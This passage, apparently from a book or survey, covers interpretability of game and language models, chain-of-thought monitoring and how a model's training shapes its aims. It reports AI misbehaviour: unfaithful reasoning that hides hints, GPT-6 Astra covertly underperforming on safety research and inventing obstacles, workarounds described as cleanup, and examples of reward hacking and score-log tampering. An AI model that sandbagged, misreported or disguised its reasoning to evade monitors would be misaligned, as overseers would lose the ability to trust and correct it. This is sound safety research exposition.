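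Once the channels have meanings, the weights that connect them are much easier to interpret. The network updates each square with a kernel, a small grid of weights that combines the values at the square and its eight neighbours. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty row and the target is square 5. The player has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. A simplified version of the process is:

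1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate "box right" at square 1, next to the player's starting push, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel copies the activation from square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel copies it from square 4 to square 3. The two halves now meet, and the route is complete.
3. Negative values at the target and at walls stop the route from growing any further.

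Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along it, square by square, until an alternative becomes stronger. When the team made the negative values at one wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, this change protected the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. Negative values in the second group also serve other purposes, such as settling conflicts between directions.

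Those conflicts arise when two routes leave the same square. The channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. When the team removed the weights between "box down" and "box right", both routes stayed active. This suppression was in place after 19 million moves, less than 1% of training, and later training mostly strengthened it.

### Predictions from the mechanism

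The network fails on some boards much larger than those it trained on because activation fades as a route gets longer. If the activation kept 80% of its strength with each added square, 11% would remain after 10 squares and 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96% and leave 29% after 30 squares, but multiplying them by 1.4 would make the activation grow without limit.

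Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real weights. They report in their appendix that a factor of 1.2 let the network solve a level with dead ends at sizes up to 40 by 40, and that at 1.4 the activations became chaotic. The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, so the exact value is uncertain. The network's final part accepts only boards of the original size, so for these tests the team replaced it with a small probe that reads off the next move.

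Another test examined how the network chooses short routes, which earn more because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The mechanism suggests that the network picks whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one, rather than comparing lengths. To test this, the team gave it two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. On ordinary levels, picking the first route to connect earns nearly the same reward as comparing lengths, so nobody could have told from the score which one the network was doing.

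The explanation doesn't yet cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. But the main parts don't seem to be an accident of one run, because four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar extension kernels, and most developed the same competition between directions.

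### How a language model recognises the answer

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, tried something similar with a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the number puzzle Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format. In one problem, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It tries combinations until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, and after each attempt it writes either "not 28" or "this works" in brackets.

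Training made the model's answers so uniform that the team could find exactly where it evaluated each attempt. Linear probes at this point distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model label a wrong attempt as correct, although the team shows only a few examples.

The team then looked for the neurons responsible. Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some of the vectors closest to the probe's direction made words such as "success" and "correctly" more likely, and others promoted words such as "failed", often in Chinese. Turning off the success neurons in the second half of the model lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures). "This" remained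 the most likely word, so these neurons contribute to the judgement but don't fully control it.

Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, mattered more. In Countdown the target number is in the prompt, so the model can check a result by looking for an earlier copy of it. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt reached it. The team ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success neurons, then turned them off one at a time.

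Turning off just three heads, all in the same layer, made the model nearly always fail to recognise the correct answer on 300 problems it had originally solved, and keep searching after reaching it. The success neurons' activity mostly fell to around zero or below. This supports a simple chain of events in which the heads find a matching number, their output activates the success neurons, and the model writes "this works".

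Turning off both the success and the failure neurons disrupted the check more than turning off the success neurons alone. In this model, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative value instead of zero, so an inactive failure neuron adds a little of the opposite of "failure", which pushes the model toward "success".

Lee and colleagues say they found critical components rather than the full mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads also produced sets that disabled the check, several of which had 8 to 17 heads. Lee and colleagues also do not explain how the model chooses which combination to try next, which is the harder part of the puzzle.

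### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network starts with random weights and estimates how good each possible move is and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

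In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether AlphaZero's network develops concepts that people would recognise. They took concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained probes to predict each concept from the network's activations at every layer and at many points in its training. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

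Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, so the network was computing something relevant to them. Many also emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. At first, its estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way. McGrath and colleagues point out that these results show only correlation, so the network may not use every concept the probes found.

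Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have, which probes for human concepts can't detect. So they compared the continuations AlphaZero chose with worse ones its search had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in activation space that separated the two using as few activations as possible. They used only positions where two versions from late in training disagreed about the best move, because those positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late.

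The team kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from example positions and apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, leaving less than 2% of the original directions.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining ideas. Each solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved a new set. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Each set had 12 or 16 positions, and the fourth player's gain was a single position. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 positions before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice or from easier positions in the second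 set.

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move. Its planned line then retreated the bishop to the square a grandmaster had chosen immediately. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible in one continuation. Grandmasters already knew how to provoke such weaknesses, but the long-term queen sacrifice that this one prepared was unusual.

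The evidence that AlphaZero uses these directions is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban plans. Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening some directions for known chess themes made AlphaZero choose the expected moves more often. For the unfamiliar ideas, the main evidence is that other players could learn from the examples. Neither study traced how the network computes any of its concepts from the board.

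### Random weights and pretrained ones

The game networks show that training from rewards or game results can build complex mechanisms from scratch. Training produced the Sokoban network's extension kernels and AlphaZero's concept of king safety without anyone supplying them. The designers did supply some structure, since the Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board and AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess.

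A language model couldn't realistically learn from reward alone, because without pretraining it would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. A Sokoban player choosing randomly among four moves will sometimes push a box onto a target by accident, but a language model with random weights and 100,000 possible tokens would write a particular five-token answer only about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

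A mechanism found in a trained language model may have existed before the reward training began. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked Countdown examples, and it solved the puzzles in the same style. Turning off the 33 attention heads disrupted its checking almost every time, although it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Turning off only the three most important heads had less effect than in the trained model. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The longer prompt could also explain part of the difference, because only the original model needed the examples.

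This fits the small changes to weights, predictions and features described earlier. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the training run produced every mechanism.

### Why these networks were easier to explain

The Sokoban network only plays Sokoban, and more than half of its channels hold routes. It is small enough that people can inspect every channel, and the channels line up with the board. A frontier model such as one built on DeepSeek-V3-Base has hundreds of billions of weights, is trained on many kinds of task at once, and has no board for its internals to line up with.

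The researchers also knew what to look for. Any method of planning in Sokoban has to represent future moves somehow, and Lee and colleagues chose Countdown partly because they could predict how a model might check its answers. Chess has centuries of theory, and programs that express much of it as formulas. Some of a frontier model's work, such as arithmetic, also has a known correct procedure, but nobody can write down a comparable one for other tasks, such as giving good medical advice.

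The number-puzzle result was less clear-cut in a somewhat larger model. Lee and colleagues repeated their test on a 14-billion-weight model trained by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They had to turn off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads to disrupt its checking, and even then it usually recovered. It would first reject a correct answer, then write "Wait" and accept it, so some other part of the model could still do the check.

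Explanations of larger language models have been more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, which explained many behaviours but only for the prompts it examined. An explanation based on the weights, like that of the extension kernels, applies to every board, but it may not apply to other network designs. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

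Countdown also makes checking unusually easy, because the prompt contains the number that the model has to match. In most problems, a model has to evaluate its answer using general knowledge or by checking its reasoning. Lee and colleagues speculate that similar directions in activation space represent success in those problems too, but heads that detect a copy of the target could not check the answer, because the prompt does not contain it.

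## Judging how far the written reasoning shows the internal process

Researchers have traced mechanisms in detail only in small networks or on narrow tasks. With frontier models, developers depend much more on the chain of thought, which they can read without special tools. OpenAI, for example, uses a second language model, called a monitor, to read its models' reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. A monitor's usefulness depends on how closely the text follows the computation behind the answer.

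### Why long computations reach the text

To produce a token, a language model runs the text through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, for the current token and for the ones before it. The number of layers, called the model's depth, therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the model writes a token. Only the token it has just written passes from the last layer back to the first, so a calculation too long for one pass through the layers has to continue through the text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

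Suppose a problem takes 60 operations, each needing the result of the one before, and a model can do ten of them in one pass. The model needs six passes, and after each of the first five it has to write something that carries the result forward. It can do a problem with eight operations in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write any working.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls written reasoning a unique opportunity, because a reader can check it for intent to misbehave. The paper also warns that this kind of monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. The argument above covers only computations too long for a single pass. Copying an answer from the prompt, or preferring the reply that a user seems to want, takes few steps, so a model can do either without writing anything about it. The text does have to carry the results of long computations,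 but a person may not be able to follow it. R1-Zero's reasoning, which mixed English and Chinese, was a mild case of this problem.

### A reward for the answer doesn't check the explanation

Suppose the prompt for a chemistry question includes a note that the answer is C. In one rollout the model writes that it is going by the note. In another it also picks C because of the note, but writes a plausible chemical argument. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives both the same reward, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Pretraining may favour the chemical argument, since textbook writers rarely say in a worked solution that they looked up the answer.

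A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Faithfulness is hard to check directly, because nobody has a full account of the internal process to compare the text with. Experimenters get around this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

### The hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, its faithfulness score is 25%. Some answers change between samples even without a hint, so the experimenter has to allow for switches that the hint didn't cause.

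Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

Anthropic also tested whether more training with rewards for correct answers would make the reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness improved at first, but levelled off with most uses of a hint still unmentioned. This is roughly what the two arguments above would lead us to expect, because rewarding correct answers encourages a model to put useful work into its text but doesn't require the text to be complete.

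In another experiment, Anthropic gave models a simple opportunity for reward hacking by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The reward made the hints the real reason for those answers, but according to Exame, the models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hints.

However, the hint test may be too strict. Exame describes a 2026 conference paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The test also uses influences that need little computation, which are the easiest to leave out. A model that omits a hint 75% of the time may still write down most of the working for a long proof.

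### What a monitor can predict

For supervision, a chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete record. It only has to let a monitor work out what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It therefore depends on the monitor as well as on the model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, of three types:

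- **Intervention:** the experimenter changes something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list them in advance, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the experimenter can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it from the reasoning.

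*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) scores each test by multiplying two rates: how often the monitor flags cases that have the property it is looking for, and how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Results varied by subject, and scores were very low on a test of whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user).

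Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI had several reasons to expect it to fall. A limit on length encourages a model to write less. A model might learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers, even if nobody grades the reasoning. Random drift over a long run could also weaken the connection between the text and the computation. OpenAI points out that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

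To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation for each answer and was slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this trade-off is uncertain, because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. Its direction makes sense, because a larger model can do more computation within each token.

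Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped the monitor. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the question. The monitor improved less when it saw only the reply, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did. OpenAI released most of the evaluations, along with code for the score, in April 2026, so outsiders can run the same tests on other models.

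### Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

When a verifier checks only the answer, training changes the reasoning only because some chains of thought lead to right answers more often than others. If the grader also takes the reasoning as input, the wording itself can raise or lower the reward.

This can make a large difference in GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group reach the right answer. A check on the answer gives each of them 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Suppose instead that a language model grades the rollouts, reads the reasoning as well as the answer, and gives 0.9 to the one that expresses doubts about the task and 1 to the rest. The group mean is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one with a wrong answer. Training then makes those doubts less likely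 to appear, even though the rollout's answer was correct.

Training pressure on the reasoning text can make it reveal less of the model's internal process. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's 2025 recommendation against applying strong pressure of this kind to frontier models.

The effect depends on what the grading rewards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for reducing a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, so a model can't earn the reward by satisfying a particular grader. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The method is new,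 and these results come from its developers' own tests.

### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training runs. The graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward, and they had access to the chain of thought. OpenAI built a system to detect the problem automatically, scanned earlier runs, and found that several recent models were affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives an outside assessment in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026).

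Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

1. It compared the scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference.
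2. It tracked monitorability over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For a smaller sibling, GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training without the error and got the same score.
3. It ran experiments that put deliberate pressure on the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured didn't change substantially.

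Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the training was unlikely to have done serious harm. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements that an average score wouldn't reveal. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million rollouts (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and none of the published checks would have shown it.

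Even fifteen in a million can amount to many tokens, because the training runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens, so those rollouts would contain about 150 million. The comparison of graders can't rule out an effect from seeing the reasoning either. If two graders disagree 3% of the time merely because their instructions differ slightly, that disagreement would hide a 1% effect.

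Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed statements of this kind at about 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would still usually reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The greater loss would be evidence about what the model was like, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn to omit such statements. Redwood suspects that this effect, and the effect on the reasoning of training the answers, may change monitorability more than the accident did. It also notes that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting, because several of OpenAI's claims rest on data it hasn't shared.

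### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used an updated version of the tests that gave reassuring results in December 2025.

Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly so. When the researchers compared longer chains of similar length from the two models, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two environments, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion. In both, the experimenters' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the intervention. The hint test measures the same failure. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra was also more inclined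 to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more plainly described it as bypassing a rule.

Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor had access only to actions and final answers. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's answers acknowledged the intervention more often, but some came from quirks of the tests. When the monitor had access to everything, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol.

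OpenAI measured two other properties that may help explain the change. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that required an immediate number and so left no room for working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In the earlier example, a model that could do 100 operations in one pass instead of ten would solve the 60-step problem without writing anything down.

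The other property is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case or avoiding certain words. High controllability is a warning sign because it shows that a model can change the form of its reasoning and still solve the problem. Since short chains are easier to control, OpenAI compared chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, Astra worked through a physics problem while alternating upper-case and lower-case letters throughout.

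Reinforcement learning appears to have affected Astra differently from earlier models. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that controllability fell quickly as models received more training after pretraining, but Astra's rose during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that the rise was not caused by any significant direct grading of the reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra because, in its other tests, the model respected security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. OpenAI is also looking into monitors that read activations, which could use the feature methods described earlier.

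### Later tests of Astra's reasoning

Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a November 2026 report in which OpenAI said Astra had been underperforming on safety research. Astra abandoned working solutions and described obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. On matched coding tasks, Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research.

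An OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The reasoning text didn't show which explanation was right, because it sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt but seldom the decision that followed.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible rationale may have persuaded the monitor that the action was acceptable. AISI also suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. But OpenAI's report of the result doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did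 worse, and other researchers have found cases where the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought in some tests.

### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the technology outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer. Before writing each token, a looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back through the same block, whereas an ordinary model uses each layer only once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs its 22 layers twice, which makes it as deep as a 44-layer model without adding weights.

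A looped model still writes a chain of thought, but it may need a shorter one. If looping let the earlier model do 20 operations in one pass instead of ten, it would solve the 60-step problem in three passes and write down two intermediate results instead of five. The other three would exist only as activations. The same would be true of an ordinary model twice as deep, which is why Raschka considers much of the alarm about looping overblown.

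According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do little in one pass, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. The figure is less informative about the fall in monitorability, because OpenAI measured that fall against GPT-5.6 Sol rather than GPT-4.

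Critics objected to both the model and the precedent it set. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard. Looping makes this worry more concrete because a developer can add repetitions without adding weights, although each repetition takes computing time.

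### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

Kahn reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether architecture contributed to the other change, Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

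OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) treats reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability separately. It finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does better pretraining, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

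These findings support part of each side's case. Pachocki is right that monitorability could fall without any looping, since better pretraining alone lets a model do more in its activations. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better pretraining to lower monitorability and asks every frontier developer to publish how the two are related in its own models. The critics are also right that architecture can add to the effect, but neither the depth figure nor the result on controllability shows how much it added in Astra. To find out, a developer could train two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, and compare how well each works with its reasoning switched off and how well a monitor can predict its behaviour.

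Both of OpenAI's measures are also only proxies. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. So greater control over the written reasoning doesn't prove that a model is using that control to deceive anyone.

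## Judging what aims the training has produced

Developers have to predict what a model will do in situations that training never covered, even when they can't rely on its written reasoning. One approach is to identify what the model reliably brings about when circumstances change, which researchers call its aim, goal or motivation. An aim in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, so a model can have one without feeling anything about it and without any single part of the network representing it. Rewarding correct answers doesn't determine the model's aim, for much the same reason that it doesn't determine the model's method.

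### Three aims with the same training record

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software. Each task contains a bug and a set of tests that the model can't edit. If every test passes, a program writes a 1 in a log as the reward. The tests are thorough enough that only a real repair passes them all. After training, the model might aim to produce a working program, to pass tests, or to get a 1 written in the log. All three aims lead to the same repairs during training, and so to the same reward.

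Later, a customer uses the model on a shop's billing program, where one test wrongly requires a total of £21 for a £20 order. Another customer asks the model to fix a bug and leaves the score log in a file the model can edit.

| Aim | One test expects the wrong total | The model can edit the score log |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | Keeps the total at £20 and reports the faulty test | Repairs the bug |
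| Passing tests | Changes the program to charge £21 | Repairs the bug |
| A high score | Changes the program to charge £21, if it expects a score | Writes a 1 in the log |

A small difference in average reward is enough for the policy gradient to favour one aim over another. Suppose the model picked an aim at random for each attempt, with probabilities of 0.5 for a working program, 0.4 for passing tests and 0.1 for a high score. If all three aims always earned a reward of 1, the expected gradient would be zero and the proportions would stay the same on average. If 2% of the training tasks contained a faulty test like the one in the billing program, the first aim would earn 0.98 on average and the other two would still earn 1, giving an overall average of 0.99. The expected gradients for the three logits would then be 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.005, 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. At that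 rate, passing tests would become more likely than a working program after about 25 steps of size 1.

Real training has no separate logit for each aim, and nobody knows the starting proportions. But the example shows why verifier errors matter more here than their effect on accuracy suggests. All the aims earn the same reward on 98% of the tasks, so the other 2% determine which aim the training strengthens.

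### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training will not generally produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Many textbooks instead describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward, which makes aiming for a high score sound like the natural result.

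His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then try to press the button itself, since no earlier press strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed. A clever robot would even have a reason not to press it, because doing so could make it stop putting rubbish away.

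In GRPO, the reward enters the update only as a number that multiplies a gradient. The model doesn't receive it as input, so nothing in the update rule itself makes the model represent reward or care about it.

Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people mostly care about other things. Theorems guarantee a reward-maximising result for some algorithms, but they assume that the agent explores every option. A real agent never tries most options, including most ways of seizing its own reward.

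If the argument is right, training is more likely to produce one of the first two aims than the third. The argument is still less reassuring than its title may suggest, because the model that overcharges the shop's customers isn't a reward optimizer either.

### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as holding that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of this dispute is about what "target" means. GRPO adjusts the weights to raise expected reward, so reward is the algorithm's target, but GRPO's equations don't show whether the resulting model chooses its actions in order to get reward. Turner later limited his essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, a group that includes GRPO.

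Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument. The robot learns about its button only after it has acquired other habits, whereas a language model has read about rewards, graders and test suites before its first rollout. If the model sometimes reasons about what the grader will accept, and those rollouts score slightly higher than the rest, training makes such reasoning more common. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed pretrained language models. He has since withdrawn his argument that thoughts about reward would arrive too late to become a main goal. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

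Turner also acknowledges in his essay that training on a broad set of tasks could favour reward-seeking. Knowing how to repair code helps with only some of the 21 environments in NVIDIA's Nemotron run, while working out what the verifier accepts could help with all of them. But he points out that such training selects just as strongly for simply doing each of the rewarded activities.

Some people expect training to produce reward-seeking, some expect a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), gives these views a common justification, that an AI with the expected motivation would behave in ways that earn high reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training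 can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, and acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them. Neither post claims that selection alone shows which expectation is right, so the evidence has to come from situations where the candidate aims lead to different actions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built such a situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In training, reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

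The team then moved the coin to random reachable places. The trained agent still avoided the enemies skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. It kept its abilities in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout, since no agent earned 10 without touching the coin. A stricter verifier would therefore not have helped.

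Agents trained on levels with more varied coin positions made the mistake less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that modest variety was enough. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. The variation separated "go to the coin" from "go to the wall" often enough that going to the coin earned more reward.

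In another of Langosco's experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the team offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and its training record is consistent with either.

These were small networks that started from random weights and couldn't be told the goal. A language model gets instructions in words and knows from pretraining what people usually mean by them, which should make some mistakes of this kind less likely. But the CoinRun fix is harder to apply to a language model. The experimenters knew to vary the coin's position, while the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess which of the many regularities in the training tasks the model might have picked up.

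### Reward hacking in code

Reward hacking starts from a different fault, a gap in the reward itself. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the problem as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 9 and 13. A program that answers "yes" for 2 and 13 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests, but it is wrong about 7.

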